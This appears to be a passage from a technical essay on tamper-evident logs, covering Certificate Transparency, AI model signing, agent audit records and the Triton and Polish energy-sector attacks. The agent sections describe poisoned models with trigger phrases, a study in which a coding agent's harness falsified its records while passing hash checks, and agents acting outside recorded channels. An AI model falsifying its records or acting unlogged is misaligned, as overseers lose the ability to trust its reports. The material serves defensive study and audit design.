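If the result equals the signed top value, d3 is in the tree. To pass off a different certificate as d3, a forger would have to find two different inputs with the same hash at one of these steps.

The proof contains one hash for each level of the tree, and each new level doubles the number of records the tree can hold. Thirty levels hold about 1.07 billion records, so a proof for a log of a billion certificates contains at most 30 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 960 bytes. With a plain hash chain, checking the oldest entry would take a billion hashes, or 32 gigabytes.

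### Proving that nobody has changed the past

Suppose a monitor, someone who watches the log, saved the top value when the log had only four records. That value was h1234. The log now has eight records, and the monitor wants to know whether the first four are still the same. The operator sends a single hash, h5678, and the monitor computes:

```
H(0x01 || h1234 || h5678)  =  top
```

The monitor uses the h1234 it saved earlier. If the operator had replaced d2 since then, the left branch of the new tree would have a different value, and no h5678 would make the monitor's computed root hash match the new tree's root unless the operator had broken the hash function.

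The four-record case is easy because the old tree is a complete branch of the new one. If the monitor had instead saved the top value at three records, it would have H(0x01 || h12 || h3), which appears nowhere in the larger tree. The operator would send h3, h4, h12 and h5678. The monitor would use h12 and h3 to rebuild the old top value, and all four to rebuild the new one. A proof of this kind needs at most one more hash than the tree has levels, so the limit for a billion records is 31 hashes, or 992 bytes.

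### Different trees for different people

Both proofs concern a single tree, and neither ensures that the operator shows everyone the same one. Suppose the operator of the eight-record log makes a second tree with a false certificate in place of d6, signs its top value as well, and shows it only to the intended victims. The domain's owner sees the first tree and finds nothing wrong. Both trees extend the earlier four-record tree, so both pass the monitor's test.

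The 2013 specification describes logs as untrusted, on the grounds that people can expose a split view, in which an operator shows inconsistent versions of the log, by comparing top values. Two different signed top values for the same number of records prove that the operator cheated, but somebody has to bring them together. In *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, which replaced the 2013 specification, however, Laurie, Messeri and Stradling acknowledge that an operator can get round the checks with a split view, and conclude that clients have to treat each log as a trusted third party.

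A log operator can also cheat more crudely, by signing an SCT and never adding the certificate to the log. The SCT is only a promise to add it, and browsers generally accept it without checking for proof that the operator did.

Monitors catch some of this by downloading every entry, recomputing the top value and comparing it with the signed one. Google runs its own monitor for Chrome. *How Chrome Monitors CT Logs* (Acer, 2025) describes checks, some close to real time, on whether certificates appear in the logs, whether each tree is consistent with its earlier versions and whether the log is available at least 99% of the time. Security engineers take turns handling the alarms and aim to respond within 24 hours. However, a monitor can examine only the tree that the log's operator shows it.

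As a second defence, browser makers require SCTs from more than one log, so that hiding a certificate takes several dishonest or compromised operators. Hardenize, a company that tests websites' security settings, points out that operators could still collude. SCT auditing checks for collusion by looking in the logs for certificates that people have encountered on the web.

A third defence is to have witnesses co-sign the top value. A witness stores the last top value it signed for a log. When the operator presents a new one, the witness requests a proof that the new tree extends the old, and signs only if the proof succeeds. This takes little work because the witness does not have to read or store the certificates. Once a witness has signed a tree of eight records, it will not sign a different tree of eight records for the same log.

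The protection witnesses provide depends on how many signatures clients require. Suppose there are n witnesses and a client accepts a top value only if q of them have signed it. Two conflicting trees need 2q signatures between them, so at least 2q − n witnesses must have signed both. With five witnesses, one dishonest witness can be enough for a split view if clients require three signatures, and the operator needs three dishonest witnesses if clients require four. But under the stricter rule, clients can't accept a new top value while two witnesses are offline.

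### One wrong bit in Yeti 2022

In 2021 a hardware fault showed how unforgiving the structure is. At 01:02 UTC on 30 June, Ayer's monitor, Cert Spotter, raised an alarm about Yeti 2022, one of DigiCert's logs. It had downloaded the first 65,569,149 entries and computed their top value, which did not match the one DigiCert had signed. Ayer traced the mismatch to entry 65,562,066. He computed the correct hash of that certificate, flipped its bits one at a time, and found that flipping a single bit gave the value in the tree. In hexadecimal, the two hashes in Andrew Ayer's report to Chrome's policy mailing list begin:

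```
correct hash       b7 2e bd 9c ...
hash in the tree   b6 2e bd 9c ...
```

DigiCert could not simply correct the entry, as it would have in an ordinary database. To keep the wrong hash, it would have had to find a certificate that matched it, which would mean breaking SHA-256. Correcting the hash would have changed the top value, and DigiCert had already published a signed top value for that number of records. A second one would look exactly like a split view. An earlier log, Nimbus 2018, had survived a similar error because its tree was right and only the copy of the certificate that the operator served was wrong.

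In *Retiring DigiCert Yeti2022 Log in Chrome*, O'Brien (2021) announced that Chrome would stop relying on the log from 21 July. There was no evidence that DigiCert had done anything wrong, and O'Brien mentions hardware faults and cosmic rays as causes of such errors. Users noticed nothing because, at the time, a certificate needed SCTs from two to five logs, depending on how long it was valid, and only one of those logs had to be in good standing when the browser checked. SCTs that Yeti 2022 had issued before the cut-off still counted towards the total.

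Seven logs had failed before Yeti 2022, also without harm to web users, and Ayer argues that log failures are therefore tolerable. This seems convincing for the web, where browsers can rely on other logs and certificates expire.

One faulty memory chip could make a tamper-evident log fail every later check, and an organisation that keeps only one such log, for example of safety records, would have no other to rely on.

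Database failures ended two more of DigiCert's logs, according to *Retiring DigiCert Yeti 2022-2/2023 Logs in Chrome* (DeBlasio, 2022). In May 2020 DigiCert shut down another because an intruder might have obtained its signing key (DigiCert, 2020). Whoever holds that key can sign SCTs for certificates not in the log. The 2013 specification requires operators to sign with RSA or the P-256 elliptic curve, so a weakness in either scheme would have a similar effect.

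### Cheaper logs made of plain files

The original design has also become expensive. Let's Encrypt, a non-profit CA that issues most of the web's publicly trusted certificates, now issues more certificates in a day than existed in total in 2013. Aas (2025), in *End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs*, puts the cost of Let's Encrypt's old logs at close to a million dollars a year. Each log covered six months and filled a database of 7 to 10 terabytes, which people sometimes overloaded by trying to download the whole log. Several important logs run by others had also broken the 24-hour promise, which can lead browsers to stop accepting a log.

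The newer design, which the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda proposed in 2023, replaces the database with plain files called tiles. Each tile holds 256 neighbouring hashes from one level of the tree, or 256 certificates. Since 256 is 2^8, one tile of hashes covers eight levels, and four tiles of at most 8 kilobytes each contain all the hashes needed for a proof in a log of a billion records. This is far more data than a 960-byte proof, but the operator no longer has to compute each proof. The files are the same for everyone, so ordinary web caches can serve them. The operator also adds each certificate to the tree before returning the SCT, instead of promising to add it later.

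McPherrin (2025), in *Reflections on a Year of Sunlight*, reports that one server per log comfortably handled the writing in Let's Encrypt's trial, and cites Valsorda's estimate of about $10,000 a year for his own log. MerkleMap, a certificate-search service that refuses to support the new design, disputes the comparison in *Static Certificate Transparency*. It calculates that storing 20 terabytes in a cloud database costs only $27,600 a year, and that the whole database set-up should not exceed $200,000. Let's Encrypt may well have been overpaying, but MerkleMap's upper figure is still 20 times Valsorda's, and its argument about cost does not address the missed deadlines.

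Chrome began accepting the new logs in March 2025, on the condition that each certificate also had an SCT from an old log (DeBlasio, 2025, *Chrome CT Policy changes to accept static-ct-api logs*). DeBlasio's *Discussion* (2025), posted that November, proposed dropping the condition and gave mid-March 2026 as the earliest date at which every copy of Chrome would accept certificates without an SCT from an old log. Let's Encrypt planned to close its old logs on 28 February 2026, and its *Certificate Transparency (CT) Logs* page now lists only new ones. Monitors that have not updated their software to support the new logs can read only part of the record.

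If an operator shuts down a log before browsers stop relying on it, browsers could go on trusting certificates that monitors can no longer look up. A contributor to the mailing-list thread *Sunsetting Tuscolo2025h2* complains that operators have done this repeatedly.

### Merkle tree certificates

The next change comes from post-quantum cryptography, whose signatures are much larger than today's. Let's Encrypt counts five signatures and two public keys in a typical TLS handshake, and two of those signatures are SCTs. With ML-DSA-44, one of the smaller standard post-quantum schemes, the signatures and keys would take up more than 14 kilobytes. Cloudflare's research suggests that at that size a meaningful share of connections would fail and the rest would slow down.

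Merkle tree certificates avoid most of this by reversing the order of signing and logging. Today a CA signs a certificate and then sends it to a log. *Merkle Tree Certificates* (Benjamin, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard, describes a design in which the CA keeps the log itself and issues a certificate by adding an entry. The CA signs the state of the log, and outside cosigners, acting as witnesses, check that the log has only grown and add their own signatures. The certificate consists of the site's details, a proof that the entry is in the tree, and these signatures.

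A browser that is up to date can do without the signatures. From time to time the CA marks the current size of its log as a landmark, and browsers download the matching hashes in the background, with the cosigners' signatures already checked. A site then needs to send only its details and a proof that leads to one of those hashes. Its server still signs the handshake itself, so one signature and one key remain:

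| | Signatures | Public keys | Proof | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today, with the P-256 curve | 5 × 64 bytes | 2 × 64 | None | 448 bytes |
| Today, with RSA-2048 | 5 × 256 | 2 × 256 | None | 1,792 |
| Today's design with ML-DSA-44 | 5 × 2,420 | 2 × 1,312 | None | 14,724 |
| Merkle tree certificate with ML-DSA-44 | 1 × 2,420 | 1 × 1,312 | Up to about 800 | About 4,500 |

The proof size is Valenta's estimate for the whole web, from *MTC experiment early results*. Let's Encrypt describes the new handshake as smaller than today's, which is hard to reconcile with these figures, but the new handshake is less than a third of the size the present design would need. A new site has to use the longer form, with signatures, until the next landmark. Landmarks came every hour in the trial Valenta describes, which covered 1,000 domains and half the users of a test version of Chrome.

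Google's *Cultivating a robust and efficient quantum-safe HTTPS* (2026) says it is impossible to issue such a certificate without including it in a public tree, but the proof guarantees only that the certificate is in a tree. Whether that tree is public depends on the cosigners. A CA could build a second tree in private, just as a log operator can today. A contributor to another mailing-list thread, *Merkle Tree Certificates (a.k.a. Photosynthesis)*, explains how this would be handled by mirrors, which are cosigners that also keep a full copy of the log. If browsers require signatures from enough mirrors, they will reject a tree that too few mirrors have seen, and monitors can read any tree that browsers accept. The draft makes mirroring optional, so the protection will depend on what each browser requires.

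The draft also lets CAs and mirrors delete entries that expired long ago. This keeps the logs to a manageable size, but a researcher who wants to study an old incident will need someone else's copy.

Chrome has no immediate plan to accept traditional post-quantum certificates on the public web, so CAs have a strong reason to adopt the new design. Google intends to start with established log operators in the first quarter of 2027 and to admit other CAs from the third quarter. Let's Encrypt is aiming for a test service in late 2026 and a full one in 2027. Zorz (2026) reports in *Post-quantum website certificates from Cloudflare are scheduled for early 2027* that Cloudflare plans to become a CA and issue Merkle tree certificates from the first quarter of 2027. Cloudflare's applications to the four main browser and operating-system makers were still pending in September.

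### Why the logs are not a blockchain

A transparency log and a blockchain both use hashes to protect a shared history, but they divide the work differently.

| | Certificate log | Public blockchain such as Bitcoin |
|---|---|---|
| Who may write | Anyone whose certificate leads back to a recognised CA | Anyone, usually for a fee |
| Who must agree on the next entry | Only the operator, and others check afterwards | The participants, under a shared rule |
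| What it costs | About $10,000 a year for Valsorda's log | Enough computing power to outmatch any attacker |

Bitcoin needs agreement in advance because someone can try to spend the same coin twice, and everyone then has to agree on which payment came first. Two certificates for the same website do not conflict in this way, and the log only has to make both visible. One server is therefore enough, because its operator can add entries without asking anyone. But the system depends on a few browser makers, who decide which logs to accept and when to drop one. The same arrangement suits other records that need to be visible but do not conflict with each other, such as releases of software and AI models.

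## Signing AI models and recording what AI agents do

Most people who run an open AI model download it from a hub, a website that hosts models from many publishers. The largest files hold the model's weights, often billions of numbers, and nobody can tell by reading them whether someone has changed a few. Model signing lets users check that they have the files the publisher released. When a model works as an agent, for example by sending emails or editing databases, people may also need a reliable record of what it did, which is harder to provide.

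### How a publisher signs a model

Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe a common signature format from the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body. Publishers can use it with ordinary keys and certificates. The default option is Sigstore, a project that lets people sign software without looking after a long-term key. With Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), the process runs as follows:

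1. The tool hashes every file in the model and lists the file paths and hashes in a manifest.
2. The publisher logs in with a Google, GitHub or Microsoft account, and Sigstore's certificate authority issues a short-lived certificate for that account.
3. The tool signs the manifest, and Sigstore enters the signing event in a public transparency log.
4. The tool saves the manifest, the signature, the certificate and a proof that the log contains the entry in one small file, which the publisher distributes with the model.
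5. The user's copy of the tool checks the signature, the account name and the proof. It then hashes the downloaded files and compares the results with the manifest.

Suppose a model has three files. With made-up hashes, cut to four bytes, the signed manifest contains:

```
config.json            41 7c e0 92
tokenizer.json         d8 05 3b 6f
weights.safetensors    9a e1 47 c3
```

An intruder at the hub changes one weight from 0.5 to −0.5. In a common 16-bit format, this flips a single bit:

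```
 0.5    0011 1000 0000 0000
-0.5    1011 1000 0000 0000
```

The file stays the same size and the model still loads. But when the user's tool hashes the three files, it gets:

```
config.json            41 7c e0 92    matches
tokenizer.json         d8 05 3b 6f    matches
weights.safetensors    2f 60 b9 1d    does not match
```

The tool rejects the model. If the intruder also puts the new hash in the manifest, the publisher's signature no longer matches the manifest. The intruder could sign the new manifest from another account, and that signature would be valid, so the user has to tell the tool which account should have signed it.

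Signing one manifest for the whole set of files detects missing files and mixed releases. If each file were signed separately, someone could combine the configuration from one release with the weights from another, and every signature would still pass. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025), a walkthrough of the tool, shows that the check fails when the configuration file is deleted from a signed copy of IBM's Granite model. The tool can still hash the files in parallel, which matters when the weights take up tens of gigabytes.

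Sigstore's short-lived certificates reduce the damage from stolen keys. A thief can use a stolen long-term signing key for months, whereas a Sigstore certificate soon expires, and the log entry records when the model was signed. An attacker who takes over the publisher's account can still sign a false model, but this leaves an entry in the public log. As with website certificates, the entry helps only if the publisher monitors the log for signatures it did not make.

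Since March 2025, NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue, according to *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), another industry group. CoSAI calls NGC the first major model hub to do this at scale. Adoption elsewhere is harder to judge. In April 2025 Red Hat still hoped the project would integrate with Hugging Face, a popular hub, and the October 2025 release of the signing tool is labelled "alpha".

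### What a valid signature leaves open

A signature protects the files from signing until the user checks them. If someone has poisoned the training data so that the model misbehaves when its input contains a certain phrase, the publisher will sign the poisoned model and every check will pass. CoSAI also warns that an insider could tamper with a model between the end of training and its release, and recommends signing at both points. A publisher can add signed claims about the training data or test scores, but users then have to trust whoever made the claims. Some proposals for AI chips aim to prove facts about a training run more directly.

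Protecting a model after it has been checked is just as important. CoSAI recommends verifying a model immediately before loading it from disk, as well as after the download, because an intruder could replace the files in between. A compromised loading program could still skip the check, or check one set of files and load another. An attacker can also change the weights once they are in memory. Red Hot Cyber describes GPUHammer, an attack that flips bits in an NVIDIA A6000 graphics card's memory by exploiting its physical behaviour. A single flipped bit cut an image-recognition model's accuracy from 80% to less than 1%, and the signed file on disk would still have matched its manifest.

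In October 2026 NVIDIA and the security company Eclypsium demonstrated a related problem. Garland (2026), in *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure*, reports that compromising the infrastructure under a model could affect the model and its reasoning without being detected by traditional security controls. Both companies have a commercial interest in this finding. Eclypsium sells security for AI infrastructure and has joined NVIDIA's programme for start-ups (Eclypsium, 2025), and NVIDIA sells chips with attestation. The general point is still sound, because an ordinary hypervisor can rewrite a virtual machine's memory, including any weights it holds. Model signing therefore needs measured boot and remote attestation underneath it, and both have limits.

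### Keeping a log of an agent's actions

An AI agent consists of a language model and a harness, the program that passes messages to the model and carries out the tool calls it requests. The harness usually also writes the log. If an agent deletes a company's database, investigators will want to know which command ran, which safety rule was checked and whether a person approved it. An ordinary log may contain this information, but the company can edit it.

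Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, describe a log designed for such disputes. Each entry records the action the model proposed, the safety rules applied to it, any human approval, the command that actually ran and its effects. It also records the documents the agent had read, the versions of its software, and any other agent that delegated the task. The recorder links the entries in a hash chain and builds a Merkle tree over every 100 of them. If M(t) is the top value of batch t, the recorder computes

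```
R(t) = H( M(t) || R(t-1) )
```

and publishes R(t) on a blockchain. Deleting a whole batch would leave a gap, because the next R(t) depends on it. The recorder can encrypt each entry with its own key, so a company can show an auditor three entries out of a thousand without revealing the rest.

On a laptop-class machine, the full system took a median of about 48 microseconds per entry, against 20 for plain logging, and used 512 bytes instead of 272. About one entry in a hundred took about 30 milliseconds because the recorder also had to build a tree and sign the result. *AuditWeave* (2026) reports a similar speed for another system, about 44,600 hash-chained events a second on one processor core, or 22 microseconds each. That is 93 times slower than adding an item to a list in memory, but a call to a language model typically takes tens or hundreds of milliseconds, so the hashing adds well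 under 1% to the agent's running time.

Bindschaedler and colleagues also tampered with a log of 10,000 entries. The hash chain alone revealed edits and deletions at nine of the ten positions they tried, but missed those at the last entry because nothing came after it. Adding the trees made those changes detectable too. The researchers could detect a fork, a second log with its own consistent hashes, only by comparing it with the values already published.

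Even with published values to compare against, an intruder can write false entries from the moment of the break-in onwards. One defence is to keep the log on a separate machine. In *aiAuthZ* (2026), the agent must send its requests through a gateway on another host, which decides whether to allow each action, keeps the hash chain and issues receipts. Someone who takes over the agent then cannot rewrite the log without also breaking into the gateway. The receipts use an HMAC, a check value computed with a secret key. Anyone who can verify an HMAC can also forge one, so outsiders have to rely on the gateway to check receipts, whereas digital signatures would let them check receipts themselves.

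### Receipts under the SCITT architecture

If every company used its own format for such receipts, outsiders would need different software for each. In June 2026, the IETF published a general design called Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust (SCITT), which extends the idea of certificate logs to signed statements about anything, from firmware to audit reports.

The party making a statement, called the issuer, signs it and submits it to a transparency service. The service checks the signature and applies its registration policy. It then adds the statement to an append-only log, where it must also publish the policy, and returns a receipt, a signed proof that the log contains the statement. The issuer attaches the receipt to the statement, and anyone who has the service's public key can check both without going online. An issuer can register the same statement with several services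 so that a buyer does not have to depend on one.

An individual draft submitted to the IETF applies this to AI agents. Each receipt would record what the agent did, for whom, under which policy and with what verdict. The draft uses "receipt" for the agent's signed statement, while SCITT uses it for the log's proof. The agent's receipts form a hash chain, but the chain alone cannot prevent someone from showing different histories to different people or quietly dropping the latest entries. Registering the receipts with a transparency service protects against both.

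The IETF's architecture states that transparency "does not prevent dishonest or compromised Issuers", but holds them accountable. The service normally checks who signed a statement, but it cannot verify that the agent did what the statement describes.

### An unchanged log can still be false or incomplete

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves formally that signatures, hash chains and outside copies of the hashes cannot establish that a log is complete. For example, if an agent sends three emails, of which a person approved only the first two, and the log omits the third, the log is identical to that of an agent that sent only the first two. Its signatures and hashes are valid in both cases, so nobody can tell the two agents apart by examining the log alone.

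Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, examined sixteen agent frameworks and found that in every one the harness was the only writer of the record. They added a hash chain to aider, a coding agent, and made its harness write false records. The harness left out the model's reply in 14 runs and added a sentence the model had never produced in another 14. The hash chain passed verification in all 28 runs.

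An agent's record can be incomplete even when nobody is dishonest. SWE-agent, a widely used coding agent, accepts one tool call at a time. When the model sends more than one, the harness rejects the reply, prompts the model for a single call, and records neither the reply nor the rejection. Dai and colleagues found that rejected replies were missing from the records of 19 of 28 runs with one model, although every record looked orderly.

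Careful reading does not reliably detect tampering either. Dai and colleagues made one alteration to each of 115 records. One language model detected 49% of the alterations and wrongly flagged 5% of the clean records. Another detected 85% but wrongly flagged 42% of the clean records. A human panel detected 37% of the alterations.

A second, independent record worked far better. The researchers ran the agents in a sandbox that kept its own record of the messages between the harness and the model and the processes the harness started. An entry found only in the sandbox's record suggested that the harness's record had left something out, and an entry found only in the harness's record suggested that it had been made up. On one set of runs, with all the rules fixed in advance, this comparison caught 64 of 66 alterations and flagged none of 84 clean records. However, the researchers controlled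 the sandbox and had no reason to falsify its record, whereas a company that runs both the agent and the second record could falsify both.

Zhao gives an invented example of how an auditor might use separate records. A firm claims that "a person approves every external email". To make this testable, Zhao narrows it to emails with attachments that the agent sent outside the firm in March, and requires a prior approval that names the recipient and the attachment. The agent, the server that issues approvals, and the mail gateway each write their own record.

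| Email | Agent's log | Approval server | Mail gateway | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Names an approval | Has a matching approval | Delivered | Met the policy |
| Second | Has only a click in the chat window | Has none, and its log is complete | Delivered | Broke the policy |
| Third | Names no approval | Lost its log for that hour | Delivered | Undecidable |
| Fourth | No entry | Has none | Delivered | Undecidable, since a person may have used the agent's account |

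The second email alone disproves the firm's claim. To prove it, the auditor would have to match every delivery in March to an approval and be confident that no email could bypass the gateway. Even then, the records would not show whether the person who approved an email had understood it.

Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest running the gateway inside a TEE, though they have not built this, so that an auditor could use remote attestation to check that nobody had disabled the recording. The attestation would be good evidence about the gateway's software unless someone had stolen an attestation key, as in TEE.fail. But an agent with another route to the internet could still act without being recorded.

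### Article 12 of the EU AI Act

Zhao notes that Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. Whether an agent counts as high-risk depends on what people use it for. According to the National Law Review, the category includes AI used in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure.

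These rules were due to apply to such uses from 2 August 2026. An amending regulation, which came into force on 27 July according to FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026), moved the date to 2 December 2027. For AI built into products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices and machinery, the date is now 2 August 2028.

Bindschaedler and colleagues note that Article 12 does not require a blockchain or any cryptographic protection. Zhao adds that it does not specify which records would settle a claim or who should write them. A log that only the harness writes might therefore satisfy the article but be of little use against a company that wants to hide something. Technical standards could fill part of the gap. In September 2026, an international standard on AI logging was at the final-draft stage and a European one was awaiting approval.

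### Does a blockchain add anything?

*A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that a log inside the operator's own domain still requires trust in the operator, so it argues for publishing the hashes of agent records on a blockchain. Independent witnesses, like those for certificate logs, can also put the hashes outside the operator's control.

Publishing hashes of an agent's log on a blockchain can be inexpensive. Bindschaedler and colleagues estimate that publishing the hashes for 100,000 events, in batches of 100, would cost $6,885 on the main Ethereum network but only $2.30 on a cheaper network built on top of it. At one event a second, that covers about 28 hours of an agent's work. Entries are exposed to tampering by an intruder until their batch is published, which at this rate takes up to 100 seconds. Batches of 10 would reduce that to 10 seconds and raise the cost on the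 cheaper network to about $23.

They mainly argue that a blockchain needs no agreement in advance. If one company's agent gives a task to another company's agent and something goes wrong, the two companies may not have chosen a log or witnesses that both trust, but either can read a public blockchain. This advantage is real but limited, because both companies still need to know which blockchain account belongs to the recorder, and Bindschaedler and colleagues leave the operator to announce this separately. If the operator could name different accounts to different people, it could also show them different histories. The companies must also arrange for someone to keep the log entries, because the blockchain holds only their hashes.

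The comparison is also somewhat unfair to transparency logs. Bindschaedler and colleagues list them as depending on trust in the operator, but independent witnesses greatly reduce that dependence. They compared their full system only with stripped-down versions of itself, not with established alternatives such as signed or time-stamped logs. They accept that ordinary hash chains with write-once storage are enough for internal audits, and that companies that have agreed on an auditor may do better with a transparency log or a time-stamping service. *Mandato* (2026) takes the time-stamping approach and plans to use officially recognised EU services, whose stamps carry a legal presumption of integrity.

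Two companies whose agents regularly work together have a contract in which they can name witnesses. A blockchain is most useful to strangers who discover only after an incident that they need a shared record. It can't show an email that the agent never logged. As Zhao points out, records on a blockchain need a second writer as much as any other records do.

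## Industrial control systems: the Triton attack and the 2025 attack on Polish energy sites

Operational technology (OT) is the equipment and software that runs physical processes, such as turbines, pumps and chemical reactors. Disconnecting an office computer after a suspected intrusion may lose a day's work, but disconnecting a plant computer that controls a reactor's cooling can cause an accident. Plant engineers therefore usually put safety and availability well ahead of secrecy. A trusted execution environment (TEE) does little for safety or availability, because the host computer can still stop it from running.

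Controllers also stay in service for decades. Installing an update can mean stopping production, so operators put updates off, and outdated cryptography is hard to replace. The need for emergency access weakens security further. *TRISIS Malware* (2017), an analysis of the Triton attack by the security company Dragos, notes that safety controllers typically came with two built-in accounts that their owners could not control, so that an administrator could always get in. A moderately skilled intruder could find and use the same accounts.

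### How Triton stopped a refinery

A large plant has two sets of controllers. The ordinary controllers keep temperatures, pressures and flows at the levels operators set. The safety controllers automatically shut equipment down when they detect dangerous conditions. Engineers usually wire the two sets so that the ordinary controllers cannot keep the process running after a safety shutdown.

In 2017, intruders put malware now known as Triton on the safety controllers of a refinery on Saudi Arabia's Red Sea coast, which E&E News identifies as Petro Rabigh. The controllers were Schneider Electric's Triconex model. Each has three processor modules that run the same program and vote on what to do. If one module reads a pressure wrongly, the vote might go like this:

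```
module 1    pressure too high    shut down
module 2    pressure too high    shut down
module 3    pressure normal      keep running
result      shut down, and take module 3 out of service
```

Voting protects against a random fault in one module, such as a flipped bit, but not against someone who changes the program in all three. If the main processors fail altogether, the controller's outputs go to a state that the engineers chose in advance as safe.

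Idaho National Laboratory's *Case Study* (2022) reconstructs the attack from public reports. The intruders came in through a poorly configured firewall and used stolen passwords to reach the engineers' workstations. On 2 June they accidentally shut down one safety controller, which halted the refinery. Schneider's specialists tested the controller and attributed the shutdown to a mechanical failure, and the plant restarted after a week. The intruders remained in the network for another two months.

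At 7:43 pm on 4 August, six controllers began a safety shutdown. According to E&E News, the control-room engineers saw nothing unusual on their screens or on the plant floor. The controllers had compared the programs on their redundant processors, and the check had failed. The refinery stayed down for ten days and lost an estimated $938,000 in revenue.

In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns*, prosecutors allege that the intruders designed Triton to let the refinery run unsafely while everything appeared normal, and that a fault caused both shutdowns. If so, the refinery escaped damage because the attackers made a mistake and the controller was designed to stop when it detected an internal mismatch.

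Dragos argues that breaching a safety controller's security does not endanger anyone as long as the controller still fails safely. The refinery's safety system did fail safely, but the attackers presumably did not intend it to. *Cyber Risk to Mission Case Study* (Jeffries, Saravia and colleagues, 2022) reports that researchers have since confirmed the malware's capability in test environments. Failing safely also gives an attacker an easy way to halt production. Dragos considers a shutdown much more likely than physical damage, which would take detailed knowledge of the particular plant.

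### A key left in program mode

Each Triconex controller has a physical key switch on its front panel. The controller blocks changes to its program when the key is in the "run" position and allows them when it is in the "program" position. Nobody can turn the key over a network, so the switch is a simple and strong hardware protection. At the refinery, someone had left the key in the program position while the plant was running, and E&E News reports that the intruders could overwrite only the controllers in program mode.

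In Control Global's *First cyber attack on unguarded SIS reported*, Schneider's Andrew Kling says the customer made a series of missteps, of which the key position was probably the most significant. Another was connecting the safety system to a network that intruders could reach from the business side. This account is only partly fair. Investigators later found that Triton exploited a previously unknown flaw in the controller's firmware, although Dragos had at first written that it used no inherent vulnerability in Schneider's products. Schneider's specialists had also examined a controller in June without recognising an attack.

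The refinery runs the same whichever position the key is in, so nothing reminds an engineer to turn it back, and leaving it in program mode saves a walk to the cabinet before the next change. DigiNotar's hardware security module had a similar weakness, because an intruder could use its keys whenever staff had activated them. Schneider advises removing the key and locking it away when nobody is configuring the controller, according to Automation World's *Cyber Attack Hits Safety System in Critical Infrastructure*, but this still depends on habit. Jeffries and colleagues suggest an alarm that sounds when a safety controller enters program mode, which is better because a second person then learns of the lapse.

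*MAR-17-352-01 HatMan* (2019), an analysis by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), found that a controller already infected with Triton accepts the attacker's commands whatever position its key is in, so turning the key back after an intrusion does not stop the attacker. Triton changes the firmware in memory while the controller is running, so measured boot would probably have missed it. A full reset removes the changes.

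Newer Triconex models require a digital signature on program changes. CISA regards this as a stopgap because the signing certificates are on the engineers' workstation, and an intruder who controls the workstation can use them. It recommends preventing attackers from reaching the controllers.

### The attack on Polish wind and solar farms

On 29 December 2025, during cold weather and snowstorms, attackers struck at least 30 Polish wind and solar farms, a manufacturing company, and a combined heat and power plant that supplies nearly half a million customers. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* from CERT Polska, one of Poland's national incident-response teams, calls the attacks purely destructive and compares them to arson.

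At the farms, the attackers targeted the substation that connects each site to the grid. These substations are normally unstaffed, and the regional grid operator monitors and controls them remotely through a remote terminal unit (RTU), a controller that passes on readings and commands. The firewall at each site accepted logins from the internet with only a password. The attackers gained administrator rights on the firewalls, then damaged whatever they could reach.

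| Equipment | Sites | What the attackers did |
|---|---|---|
| Hitachi RTUs | Most farms | Installed corrupted firmware, so the units restarted endlessly |
| Mikronika RTUs | Some farms | Deleted the system's files |
| Hitachi protection relays, which detect and isolate electrical faults | Two cases | Deleted files the relays need to start |
| Computers that display the substation's state | Some farms | Ran malware that destroys data |
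| Moxa converters, which link serial equipment to the network | All farms | Reset them and gave them a new password and an unreachable address |
| Firewalls | All farms | Reset them, which erased their logs |

The grid operators lost contact with the farms and could no longer control them, but the turbines and solar panels kept generating electricity. A senior minister said Poland had come "very close" to a blackout. CERT Polska, however, concluded that although the attackers could have interrupted generation at the farms, losing all 30 sites together would not have destabilised the national grid.

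Suspicious activity at the large heat and power plant had begun months earlier. The data-destroying malware had started on more than 100 machines when security software detected it altering decoy files and stopped it. The attackers used different malware against the manufacturing company. CERT Polska thinks a language model wrote much of it, including a file-corrupting routine that was apparently meant to save time but was slower than overwriting the files completely.

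The security companies ESET and Dragos first blamed a group linked to Russian military intelligence, while CERT Polska traced the attackers' infrastructure to a group linked to the Federal Security Service (FSB). According to The Record's *Russia's FSB blamed for Poland grid attack*, the UK and the EU formally attributed the attack to the FSB in July 2026. The Kremlin denies carrying out such operations.

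### Firmware signing that nobody had switched on

Secure boot and signed updates are meant to prevent exactly what happened to the Hitachi RTUs. Hitachi had added a signature check for new firmware in version 13.2.1, but the owner had to switch it on. CERT Polska found four versions in use at the farms:

```
12.6.6.0    no signature check
12.7.3.0    no signature check
13.1.1.0    no signature check
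13.5.2.0    signature check available, but switched off
```

None of the devices that supported the check had it on. Even if it had been on, an attacker might have bypassed it through a known flaw in firmware versions before 13.7.7. The owners would have had to update the firmware, switch on the check, and later update the firmware again. This will be difficult for any plant that postpones updates to avoid interruptions, and many operators will never learn that the optional setting exists. A manufacturer can avoid this last problem by shipping devices with the check on.

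Firmware signing would have protected only one kind of equipment in the table. The attackers got into the RTUs, relays and Moxa converters with the manufacturers' default passwords. They already knew a default password set when the display computers were installed. Where someone had set a different password, the attackers failed to guess it and left the computer undamaged. In this attack, changing the default passwords would probably have prevented more damage than signing firmware.

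As with AI models, signing does not help if someone alters the software before its release. US prosecutors allege that FSB officers did something like this between 2012 and 2014 by hiding malware called Havex in legitimate updates for industrial software. Together with other methods, this put malware on more than 17,000 devices.

### The second heat plant

In August 2026, CERT Polska disclosed that a smaller heat and power plant serving about 50,000 residents had also been attacked on 29 December. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* describes how the attackers stopped the controllers for a steam turbine and the plant's water treatment, and set new passwords to lock the staff out. The plant briefly stopped generating heat and electricity together, but customers did not lose heat or electricity.

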